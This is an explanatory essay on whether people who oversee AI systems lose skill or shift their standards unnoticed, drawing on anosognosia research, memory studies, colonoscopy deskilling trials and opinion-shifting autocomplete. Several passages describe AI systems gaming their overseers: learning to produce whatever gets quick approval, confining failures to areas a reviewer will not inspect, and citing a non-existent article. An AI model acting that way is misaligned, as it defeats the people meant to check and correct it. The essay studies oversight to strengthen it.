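# Overseeing AI systems that may impair their evaluators' judgment, and what medical assessment can contribute

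## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. An evaluator is a person whose judgments help to train, approve, correct or stop an AI system. Oversight is only as good as evaluators' judgment, and working with the system may weaken or alter that judgment without their noticing. Doctors have long assessed patients who cannot perceive their own condition, and some of their methods may also help in assessing evaluators.

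Suppose a reviewer at a software company has spent a year reading an AI agent's code and deciding whether it goes into the product. In her first month she sent back 15% of the agent's submissions. Now she sends back 6%, and she rates the agent's work much higher than last year's. Her employer would like to see this as progress, and it may be.

But three histories could produce the same record. The agent may now write better code. The reviewer may have lost skill because she no longer writes code herself, and now misses faults she would once have caught. Or she may still notice those faults but now consider them acceptable. The table illustrates each history with invented figures. In it, "faulty" means anything she would have called faulty last year.

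| | Faulty pieces per 100 | Faulty pieces she notices | Pieces she sends back | Faulty pieces she approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| This year, better output | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| This year, weaker skill | 20 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| This year, changed standard | 20 | 15 | 6 | 14 |

Her employer sees only the number she sends back, which is 6 in all three cases. Nobody has the information in the last column, which is what matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* about reviewers who overrule an agent less and less often. The reviewers may be growing more acquiescent, rather than the agent getting better. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a parallel case in which a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI may become worse at noticing what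 a draft has left out.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give the problem a formula. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and can vote that both are bad. In their model a voter holds a threshold *r*, the quality an answer must reach, and rejects an answer whose perceived quality *q* falls short of it. How good an answer seems varies with the answer itself, with the difficulty of the task and with the care the voter takes in reading it. For the reviewer, then, a rejection means *q* < *r*. Rejections become rarer if the code improves, which raises *q*. They also become rarer if she notices fewer flaws, which raises *q* although the code is the same, or if her threshold *r* drops. (Easier assignments would do it too; assume that the work has stayed equally hard.)

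Several of these changes can happen at once, and the record may then show none of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average Arena model of August 2024 would score about 78% against one of May 2023, a large improvement. Yet visitors voted "both are bad" 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. The researchers think people became harder to satisfy about as fast as the models improved. Standards can therefore become harsher over time, not only more lenient like those of the reviewer in the example.

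### Why asking the reviewer does not settle it

Asking her would not reveal which of the three histories occurred, because under all three she would sincerely say that the agent has improved. If she has lost skill, she doesn't notice the faults she misses, so the code looks clean to her. If her standard has moved, the present one feels right to her, and she can detect the change only by recalling how she judged a year ago.

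In one experiment, people's confidence in AI-written code revealed little about whether they had missed a defect in it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants then rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that the code met all the requirements. They had missed the defect in 43 of the rated cases, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they dealt with it.

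Self-reports were somewhat informative in this study. Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Sixteen caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But they were comparing two tasks from a single session, whereas the reviewer would have to compare today with a day last year, and her idea of a thorough check may have changed in between. In interviews before the experiment, several regular users of AI said they had recognised their own lapses only when an output visibly failed. One of them noticed the lapse after finding that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

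### Where human judgment enters

If the reviewer's judgment has slipped, some bad code gets into one product. Other evaluators' judgments have a longer reach.

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they preferred. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a loop. Tired or disengaged overseers approve quickly, the developer treats their approvals as evidence of success, and the next version of the system produces more of what gets quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Changes in raters' standards distort training even when everyone is paying attention, because ratings from different years then reflect different standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used ratings from 63 researchers to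 tune a system that proposes research ideas. The system's apparent gains disappeared once they corrected for changes in how the same researchers rated one unchanged idea. However, the average change in those ratings (0.44 points out of 10) was too small to rule out chance.

People also approve AI agents' actions one by one. The best figures come from Anthropic, an AI developer with a product to promote. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about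 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would. The decline within a session also looks more like habit or fatigue than a year's loss of skill. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has made it the default on several of its plans. There, it replaces users' individual approvals, but people still decide which actions it should block and whether it blocks enough of them.

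Approving each action is only one form of oversight. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing its actions afterwards. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and rare failures are harder to notice.

Whether to release a model is also a human decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group was responsible for recommending safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw those decisions. Risk assessments under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 draw on tests of the model and consultation with internal and external experts. The members of such groups are evaluators in the same sense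 as the code reviewer, and many of them presumably use the systems they assess.

### Lost skill and shifted standards

The reviewer herself may have changed in two ways, through deskilling or drift. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it. Drift is a change over time in the standard a person applies, so that they rate the same item differently. In the table, the reviewer lets 14 faulty pieces through in either case, but deskilling and drift would be detected in different ways.

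Tests with known correct answers can detect lost skill without relying on anyone's taste. Dissanayake and colleagues hid defects in their code and found that participants dealt with 28 of 71. An employer could test the reviewer the same way. If she had lost skill, she would miss the planted mistakes. If only her standard had changed, she would notice them but accept some, or deny that they were mistakes.

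The second difficulty also arises in medical questionnaires. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, an extreme acute pain, and afterwards rates the back pain at 3, though it hurts as much as before. The patient can now imagine a worse pain, so the same back pain gets a lower number. Researchers call this kind of response shift recalibration. Examining the back cannot show whether 5 or 3 is correct because, as Vanier and colleagues point out, the respondent is the only standard for a self-report. The effect seems to be common. *Response shifting* (2026) reviewed 14 interview-based studies, and in ten of them the researchers interpreted some findings as evidence of recalibration.

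Much of what evaluators judge about AI resembles the pain scale more than the planted defect. Mitchell and colleagues note that long texts and pieces of code often have no single correct answer. Whether an explanation is clear enough, or a plan cautious enough, depends on what the people judging it will accept. A company can write an answer key for such questions, but it has to ask evaluators what belongs in the key, so the key will reflect any drift they all share.

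Unlike a loss of skill, a change in standards may be an improvement, and people often revise their criteria for good reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who graded a language model's outputs changed their grading criteria in response to the outputs they saw. The researchers called this criteria drift and likened it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they discover which errors are common. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly interprets such changes as evaluators naturally updating their beliefs about what matters when they see new evidence. The reviewer's standards improve if she stops demanding long code comments because she has learned that nobody reads them, but they get worse if she stops asking whether the code handles rare cases because the agent always sounds sure that it does. Her ratings would rise either way, so telling the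 two apart would require knowing why she changed her standards or what later happened to the product.

In practice, one kind of change can lead to the other. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes dosimetrists, who plan the doses in radiotherapy, accepting an AI tool's first plan and exploring fewer alternatives by hand. The usual measures of speed, throughput and accuracy did not detect this. At first, the change is in how much checking seems enough to them. After some years without practice, they could become unable to produce the alternatives.

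### Anosognosia, and what doctors do about it

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit, caused by the same illness or injury that produced the deficit. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", after observing two patients who did not seem to know that a stroke in the right half of the brain had paralysed the left side of their body. In severe cases, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025), a patient asked to clap cannot do it, still does not acknowledge the paralysis, and may even claim to have clapped. Gainotti (2026) adds in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that a patient can deny one disability while freely admitting another. Doctors now also use the term for unawareness of many other deficits,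 including problems with memory, language and sight.

The phenomenon was described long before it was named. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025) retells a story from the Roman philosopher Seneca about a woman who had suddenly gone blind and did not know it. She kept asking her keeper to take her out, saying the house was dark. She mistook a change in herself for a change in her surroundings, and the reviewer may be making the same mistake when she reports that the agent's code has become cleaner.

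The reviewer, like the patient, would have to report the problem using the faculty it may have affected. This similarity does not depend on a common mechanism. The reviewer has no brain injury, and neurologists still dispute the mechanism in patients.

Doctors have four ways of working around this. They ask an informant, someone who knows the patient well, how the patient copes in daily life. They test performance directly and can compare the result with what the patient expected. They hold structured interviews about decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. They also consult wishes the patient stated earlier, for example in an advance directive, a set of written instructions about future medical care.

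Before anyone relies on these methods for AI oversight, each has to be judged against three conditions that clinicians can usually take for granted. One is that the assessor is unimpaired. A stroke patient's impairment does not affect the neurologist who examines him, but the reviewer's colleagues and manager may have spent the same year with the same agent as she has. Newcomers may also be affected. Chen and colleagues found that people who arrived at Chatbot Arena in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023.

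Another condition is a known healthy reference level. A doctor knows that a healthy adult can raise both arms, and roughly how many words from a list a seventy-year-old should remember. No such norm exists for reviewing the code of an AI agent that did not exist two years ago, and few employers will have measured how well their reviewers performed before using AI.

Medical assessment also relies on the condition, such as a stroke, not adapting to the test. An AI system that learns from human approval, however, may come to produce whatever its evaluators tend to approve, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer will not inspect could confine its failures to those areas. A check that catches a reviewer's blind spots this year may therefore miss the ones that next year's system exploits.

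## Why people can be unaware of their own impairment

Anosognosia has several proposed causes, and healthy people also miss changes in themselves because of how memory normally works. A method that restores awareness in stroke patients will help the code reviewer only if her unawareness has some of the same causes as theirs.

### How often patients are unaware

Some stroke patients are unaware of their hemiplegia, which is paralysis of one side of the body. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) cites a review that found estimates of how many ranging from 1% to 77%. Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. When one group of researchers counted only patients who acknowledged the paralysis only after someone demonstrated it, or not at all, the rate was 10% to 18%. Unawareness is most common after strokes in the right half of the brain, for which *Systematic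 Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) gives a rate of 20% to 30%.

Unawareness after a stroke usually fades with time. In a study that followed 58 patients with right-hemisphere damage, about a third were unaware of their impairment after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Some of this recovery may be only apparent. Besharati and colleagues note that patients who have heard the same question many times may have learned the right answer without believing it.

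People with Alzheimer's disease tend to become less aware of their impairment as the disease progresses. Hallam, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?*, put the frequency of unawareness between 20% and 80%. Large studies consistently find more than 30%, according to Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi (2016), in *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease*, and in one of them 78% of people with dementia were unaware of their memory impairment. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, pooled 18 studies and found that people with mild memory impairment who still lived independently scored 0.56 standard deviations below healthy people on awareness, while people with mild Alzheimer's dementia scored 1.39 below. Early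 in the disease, a patient may complain of a bad memory and still underestimate how bad it is, so someone who reports a slight decline may have had a large one.

Psychiatrists speak of insight rather than anosognosia. Insight is a patient's recognition of their illness, their symptoms and their need for treatment. Lack of insight is common in psychosis. Xavier Amador and colleagues reported in 1994 that nearly 60% of the patients with schizophrenia in their study were moderately or severely unaware of having a mental disorder.

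### Partial and selective unawareness

Patients' awareness of their own impairment is usually a matter of degree. In the 2026 editorial, Gainotti describes three levels of unawareness. At the most severe level, patients cannot understand that they have the disability. At the next, they recognise it only when they run into trouble, which clinicians call emergent awareness. At the mildest, they are not fully aware of the disability but can anticipate that certain tasks will be hard. Some AI users described something like emergent awareness when they told Dissanayake and colleagues that they noticed their lapses only when an output visibly failed.

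Studies that test the same patients for two deficits show that people can be aware of one and not the other. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) compares unawareness of paralysis with unawareness of spatial neglect, a failure to attend to things on one side, usually the left. One study tested 57 patients soon after a right-hemisphere stroke. Ten knew that their limbs were weak but not that they were neglecting the left, while two knew of the neglect but not the weakness. In another study, 12 of 36 patients were unaware of their paralysis, but 28 of the 32 with visual defects were unaware of those. Weakness is perhaps easier to discover because an arm that does not move interferes with what the patient is trying to do, whereas a patient who neglects the left half of a page has no reason to look for what is there. Mistakes that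 a reviewer approves are more like neglect than weakness, because the reviewer has no reason to look for them.

Patients' behaviour does not always match what they say about their impairment. Some admit that they are paralysed but then try to stand up and walk, while others deny it but behave as though they knew. Besharati and colleagues describe a study in which five of 12 patients with anosognosia showed tacit knowledge of their paralysis that an interview alone would have missed.

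Patients often judge other people's impairments more accurately than their own. Some who deny their own paralysis can recognise it in another patient, and Bertrand and colleagues report that people with schizophrenia who lacked insight could correctly sort written case descriptions into psychiatric illness, medical illness and no illness. Patients who deny their paralysis also retain general knowledge about movement. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes a test in which they judged the complexity of everyday actions as well as healthy people did. They know what paralysis is and which tasks it would make difficult, but do not apply this knowledge to themselves.

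### A failed comparison between intention and movement

One explanation is based on how people normally know that they have moved. When someone decides to raise an arm, the motor system issues the command and also predicts what the movement will feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with the signals returning from the arm. If they do not match, the person becomes aware that the movement has failed. According to this account, a patient with anosognosia still forms the intention and the prediction, but the comparison breaks down, so the patient experiences the movement that the brain predicted.

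Two experiments support the idea that the patient's intention to move is intact and overrides what they see. In 2008 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed patients a realistic artificial hand that sometimes stayed still. Patients with anosognosia reported seeing the still hand move significantly more often when they had intended to move their own hand than when they expected someone else to move it. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues (2012) blindfolded three patients and asked them to draw lines with the healthy right hand and circles with the paralysed left one. The lines bent into ovals, as happens when both hands really move. The patients were therefore trying to draw circles, strongly enough to disturb the other hand, and not just saying that they were drawing them.

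Brain scans partly support the account. One study found damage in areas that plan and monitor movement, while another, with 27 patients, implicated only the right posterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that researchers link to feelings about one's own body. A later study may reconcile these findings. It linked unawareness in the first days after the stroke to insula damage, and lasting unawareness to damage in the premotor cortex, among other areas. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a review of the experiments, also concludes that patients may feel movements that didn't happen because they can no longer detect and correct large differences between predicted and actual movement.

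However, this explanation covers only movement. It does not apply to a patient who forgets appointments and insists that her memory is fine, or to patients who hate the paralysed limb or believe that it belongs to someone else. It also does not explain why the unawareness lasts. A false feeling of movement could mislead a patient for a moment, but doctors and relatives then tell him that he is paralysed, and he cannot get out of bed, so something must also prevent him from learning that he is paralysed.

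### Self-knowledge that is out of date

Daniel Mograbi, Robin Morris and colleagues developed an account of why people with Alzheimer's disease fail to learn about their own impairment. As Cacciamani and colleagues describe it, a person does something and receives feedback about how it went. The brain compares the feedback with stored knowledge of what the person can usually do, and revises that knowledge if the two differ. Alzheimer's disease damages recent memories first and mostly spares old ones. The patient may therefore notice a failure but not retain it, and she continues to judge herself by the abilities she had before the illness. Researchers call this the "petrified self".

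If this account is right, patients should be realistic just after a test and unrealistic again later. Several studies found roughly this pattern, in which patients acknowledged a poor performance shortly afterwards and partly adjusted their view of themselves, but the adjustment did not become part of their lasting self-image. In one experiment that Bertrand and colleagues review, patients overestimated how well they would do on memory and word-finding tests, and overestimated less after taking them.

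In the same experiment, patients predicted their spouses' scores accurately. This could mean that only their knowledge of themselves had stopped updating, or that their knowledge of their spouses was also ten years old but still roughly right, because the spouses' abilities had declined much less. The experimenters also asked for predictions about a fictional patient with moderate impairment, but patients and healthy spouses both overestimated him, which left the question open.

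Stroke patients can be unaware of their impairment without having memory loss, so memory loss cannot be the whole explanation for them. Fotopoulou has proposed a more general explanation, in which patients hold strong prior beliefs about their bodies and give contrary evidence too little weight to change those beliefs. This could explain unawareness in both diseases, and it fits the gradual recovery of many stroke patients as contrary evidence accumulates. Besharati and colleagues themselves call the proposal speculative.

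### Invented explanations and denial

Some patients give false accounts that they believe, which clinicians call confabulation. One might say that he has just walked to the bathroom by himself and is too tired to show the doctor. Seneca's blind woman did something similar when she said that the house was dark. Confabulation helps explain how a belief survives contrary evidence, but it is less convincing as the original cause of the belief, because a patient needs an excuse for not moving his arm only if he already thinks it works. Researchers have also found that anosognosia and cognitive problems such as confabulation and memory loss can each occur without the other.

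The psychological explanation is that patients know about their impairment at some level but cannot bear to acknowledge it. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued in 1955 that "denial of illness" was a way of adapting to the stress of disability. Babinski had already seen that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years before apparently ignoring it. Other patients have sudden episodes of weeping during which they briefly recognise their condition. In a study that Gainotti discusses, negative comments on patients' performance improved their awareness of the paralysis, while positive comments had no effect. This shows that emotion matters, but we might expect patients who were defending themselves against bad news to deny their paralysis more after criticism.

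Denial also doesn't explain why the side of the injury matters. For most people, losing the use of the right arm is at least as distressing as losing the use of the left, yet anosognosia more often follows damage to the right hemisphere, which paralyses the left side of the body. Part of the imbalance comes from testing, since left-hemisphere strokes often impair language and those patients cannot answer the questions. But doctors have produced temporary anosognosia by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one hemisphere, and Gainotti concludes from these studies that the right hemisphere does have a larger role. Most researchers now expect anosognosia to have a combination of causes that differs between patients.

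### Healthy people miss changes in themselves

People can misremember what they used to think even without brain damage. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students at the start of a semester to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited 128 students with clear views, 72 believers and 56 disbelievers, to a session 7 to 11 weeks later. Each student read a text of about 1,900 words presenting research on a randomly chosen side of the question, then gave their current belief and tried to recall their original answer.

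Students who read a text against their own view were more likely to change their minds, and they tended to misremember their earlier view as closer to their new one. The more a student's belief had changed, the larger this error was. How well the students had understood and processed the text made no difference to the error. The researchers had deliberately picked a topic in which most students had no personal stake, so the experiment probably shows how easily people forget weakly held beliefs, and professional standards may be more stable.

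Older studies found the same for attitudes. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970), students wrote an essay against their own position on how much control students should have over university courses. Those who were then asked to recall their position of a week earlier gave answers that resembled their new attitudes. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) had high-school students discuss busing, which meant transporting pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. Each group consisted of students who agreed with each other and one person secretly briefed to argue the opposite. The students moved towards that person's view, and the original position they remembered was closer to their new one than to the one they had first reported.

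Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their old attitudes rather than retrieve them from memory. They start from what they think now and consider whether they are likely to have changed. Since people often assume that their views are stable, they conclude that they have always thought as they do now. People who expect to have changed can make the opposite error and overestimate the change. For example, a reviewer who assumes that a year's experience has made her more demanding could remember her old standards as laxer than they were.

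People can also lose track of a choice within seconds. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. It resembles confabulation in patients, but these people were healthy and had only received false information about their own choice.

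Expertise offers limited protection against being influenced without noticing. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to visit a house and estimate its value. The agents all received the same information about the house, except for the listing price. Those who saw a price of $65,900 valued it at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The estimates rose by about 41 cents for every extra dollar in the listing price. Yet most of the agents left the listing price out when they named their main considerations. It was not foolish to be swayed by the listing price, since it carries some information, but these agents were wrong about how they had reached their estimates. An AI system's confident assessment of its code could likewise influence a reviewer without the reviewer noticing.

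### What could apply to an uninjured evaluator

A reviewer without a brain lesion can still compare what she expected with what happened, but only if she learns what happened. A person who reaches for a cup and misses finds out at once, whereas a reviewer who approves faulty code may never hear of the fault, or may hear of it months later, when she no longer remembers the code. She can therefore be unaware that she has lost skill even though her self-monitoring works.

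The reviewer could therefore also fail to update her opinion of her own skill, which could still date from when she wrote code every day. She may not receive the bad news about her skill at all, whereas an Alzheimer's patient receives such news and forgets it. If so, she should be easier to help than the patient, because she would remember the result of a test.

The experiments on healthy people are the closest evidence for whether she would notice a shift in her own standard. They suggest that she would reconstruct last year's threshold from this year's and find little difference. She would probably find the change harder to notice than the students did, because they changed their views after a single text or discussion that they could at least point to, while she would have changed over thousands of small decisions. Motivated denial is also possible, since few people want to discover that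 they have become worse at their job, though the research on stroke patients doesn't measure how strong that motive would be in her.

### Watching oneself on video

Showing patients a recording of themselves has sometimes quickly restored their awareness of their impairment. The first published case was LM, a 76-year-old woman who was paralysed on her left side but claimed to walk around the ward and dress herself. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009) filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played her a 90-second clip. She immediately said that she had not been realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later. However, her depression score had risen above average.

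Video may work because the patient sees herself from outside, as she would see another patient, and because she watches later, when she is not trying to move and so no intention interferes with what she sees. Simply bringing the paralysed arm into view does not usually help.

Later cases had more mixed results. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2015) reports two patients, one soon after the stroke and one in the chronic stage. Both improved immediately, but the improvement did not extend to everything they could no longer do. Both also received emotional support, which may have contributed. *Knowing and not knowing* (Allum, Whittaker and Green, 2025) describes DT, a man in his fifties who watched himself in several sessions. His awareness returned dramatically and then disappeared again. According to Gainotti, DT found the discovery so distressing that he eventually tried to avoid further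 sessions.

These four patients are the only video evidence in the review by Kim and colleagues. The review found only nine studies of any treatment for unawareness of paralysis between 2006 and 2025, none of them a large controlled trial. Kim and colleagues consider video one of the more promising methods, along with training in which patients attempt an action, fail and analyse the error. Four patients in the chronic stage improved with that training. Bertrand and colleagues knew of no video study in Alzheimer's disease as of 2016.

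In the largest trial, Anthony David and colleagues (2012) showed 21 patients with schizophrenia a video of themselves during an acute episode, and showed another 19 a video of an actor with the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. There was no group that watched neither video, so some of the improvement may have been ordinary recovery. If the videos did help, watching the actor helped about as much as watching oneself.

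An employer could try the equivalent with the code reviewer by showing her pieces of code that she rejected last year, with the comments she wrote at the time. Like the video, the old verdict does not depend on her present judgment or her memory. She should judge the code again before seeing the old verdict, which could otherwise sway her as the listing price swayed the agents. The employer would also have to be able to prove that the verdict was hers and unaltered, because people readily defend choices they never made.

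Even then, an old verdict would be weaker evidence than LM's video, in which she could see that her arm did not move. The reviewer would see only that she once rejected something she now accepts, and she could reasonably reply that she was too strict last year. She would have much less room to argue if her old comment named a fault she had just failed to find. DT's relapse is a reason to repeat the exercise, and his distress is a reason to avoid humiliating the reviewer. Employers might do well to start by showing her how another reviewer's verdicts have changed, since many patients could see an impairment in someone else that they could not see in themselves.

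## How working with AI changes people's skill and judgment

An employer has reason to test the code reviewer only if working with AI can change people's skill or standards. Researchers have looked for loss of skill mainly in medicine and in short online experiments, and for changes in judgment mainly in political opinions. They have done much less research on people whose job is to evaluate AI.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

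Colonoscopy is convenient for studying deskilling because clinics already record what each doctor finds. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate lowers patients' risk of later cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

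Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the raw counts as 226 of 795 examinations before and 145 of 648 after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so if the software caused the fall, long practice did not prevent it.

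The before-and-after design leaves the cause of the fall in adenoma detection uncertain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the later patients examined without the software may not have been chosen at random, and that the earlier and later patients differed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, but this cannot explain the fall because men were more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for known differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once the software had been introduced, but unrecorded differences could be responsible.

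The study also did not report how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. If they hurried on days without the software, they had become less careful rather than less able. The average number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, so the endoscopists may have missed mostly minor ones.

In a longer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 endoscopists work without the software, then with it, then without it again. They analysed 5,013 examinations and measured the proportion in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They classed endoscopists as "less experienced" if they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

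| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group ended significantly better or worse than it began. The apparent gain among the less experienced, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists. The three in that group who had found polyps least often at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Three of the experienced endoscopists had a lower rate at the end than at the start, and three had a higher one.

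The two studies seem to disagree, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains it. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, deskilling might be real but temporary, and the reviewer could restore her skill with some weeks of writing her own code. But in a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues also looked at unaided examinations after a clinic had introduced detection software, and found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out, though, that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons, and the improvement could have hidden a loss.

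The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the software too little to lose any skill. It did not raise their detection rate while they had it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The less experienced ones did benefit from it, but they were still learning endoscopy. The trial makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, at least for polyps of that size, but it could have missed a small loss.

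One plausible mechanism involves attention. An earlier study found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when detection software was on, perhaps because the endoscopists were waiting for the software to draw a box. Someone who kept that habit without the software would search less of the image. A code reviewer could develop a similar habit if the agent always pointed out which lines to check.

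### Performance after the assistant is gone

Randomised trials give firmer evidence of cause, although the existing ones are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, which gave the solution to anyone who typed "answer?", and then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, that group solved 57%, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

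Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three with the assistant's help. In the second trial, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third trial, which used reading comprehension, the group that lost the assistant answered 76% correctly and the other group 89%. The difference in skipping was clear again, at 8% against 1%.

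How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they had mostly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

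People are unlikely to lose the ability to multiply fractions after ten or fifteen minutes with an assistant, but they did miss the practice that the others got from working through a dozen similar problems on their own. Liu and colleagues also suspect that unaided work feels slower and harder to someone used to instant answers. They propose that people who never struggle with a task don't find out what they can do unaided, which would make their view of their own ability less accurate. The trials cannot show whether any of this lasts, because the researchers tested everyone immediately. They also did not test people who stood to lose money by giving up.

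The loss of persistence may matter more for evaluators than for people doing fractions, because it is harder to detect. Participants in the experiment had to press a "skip" button to give up, so giving up was visible. If a reviewer stops looking for a hidden fault after two minutes and approves the code, her employer cannot tell that approval from one that follows a thorough search.

### Opinions that shift while people write

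Shifts in judgment are harder to measure because opinions can't be scored against correct answers. But researchers can randomly assign people to use a slanted AI tool and see whether their opinions move towards the slant. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did this with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. Their two experiments, with 2,582 participants, were published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

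In the first experiment, which Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

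For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks in advance. Those who then wrote with slanted suggestions moved away from their earlier position, while those who wrote without them did not. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the tool was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

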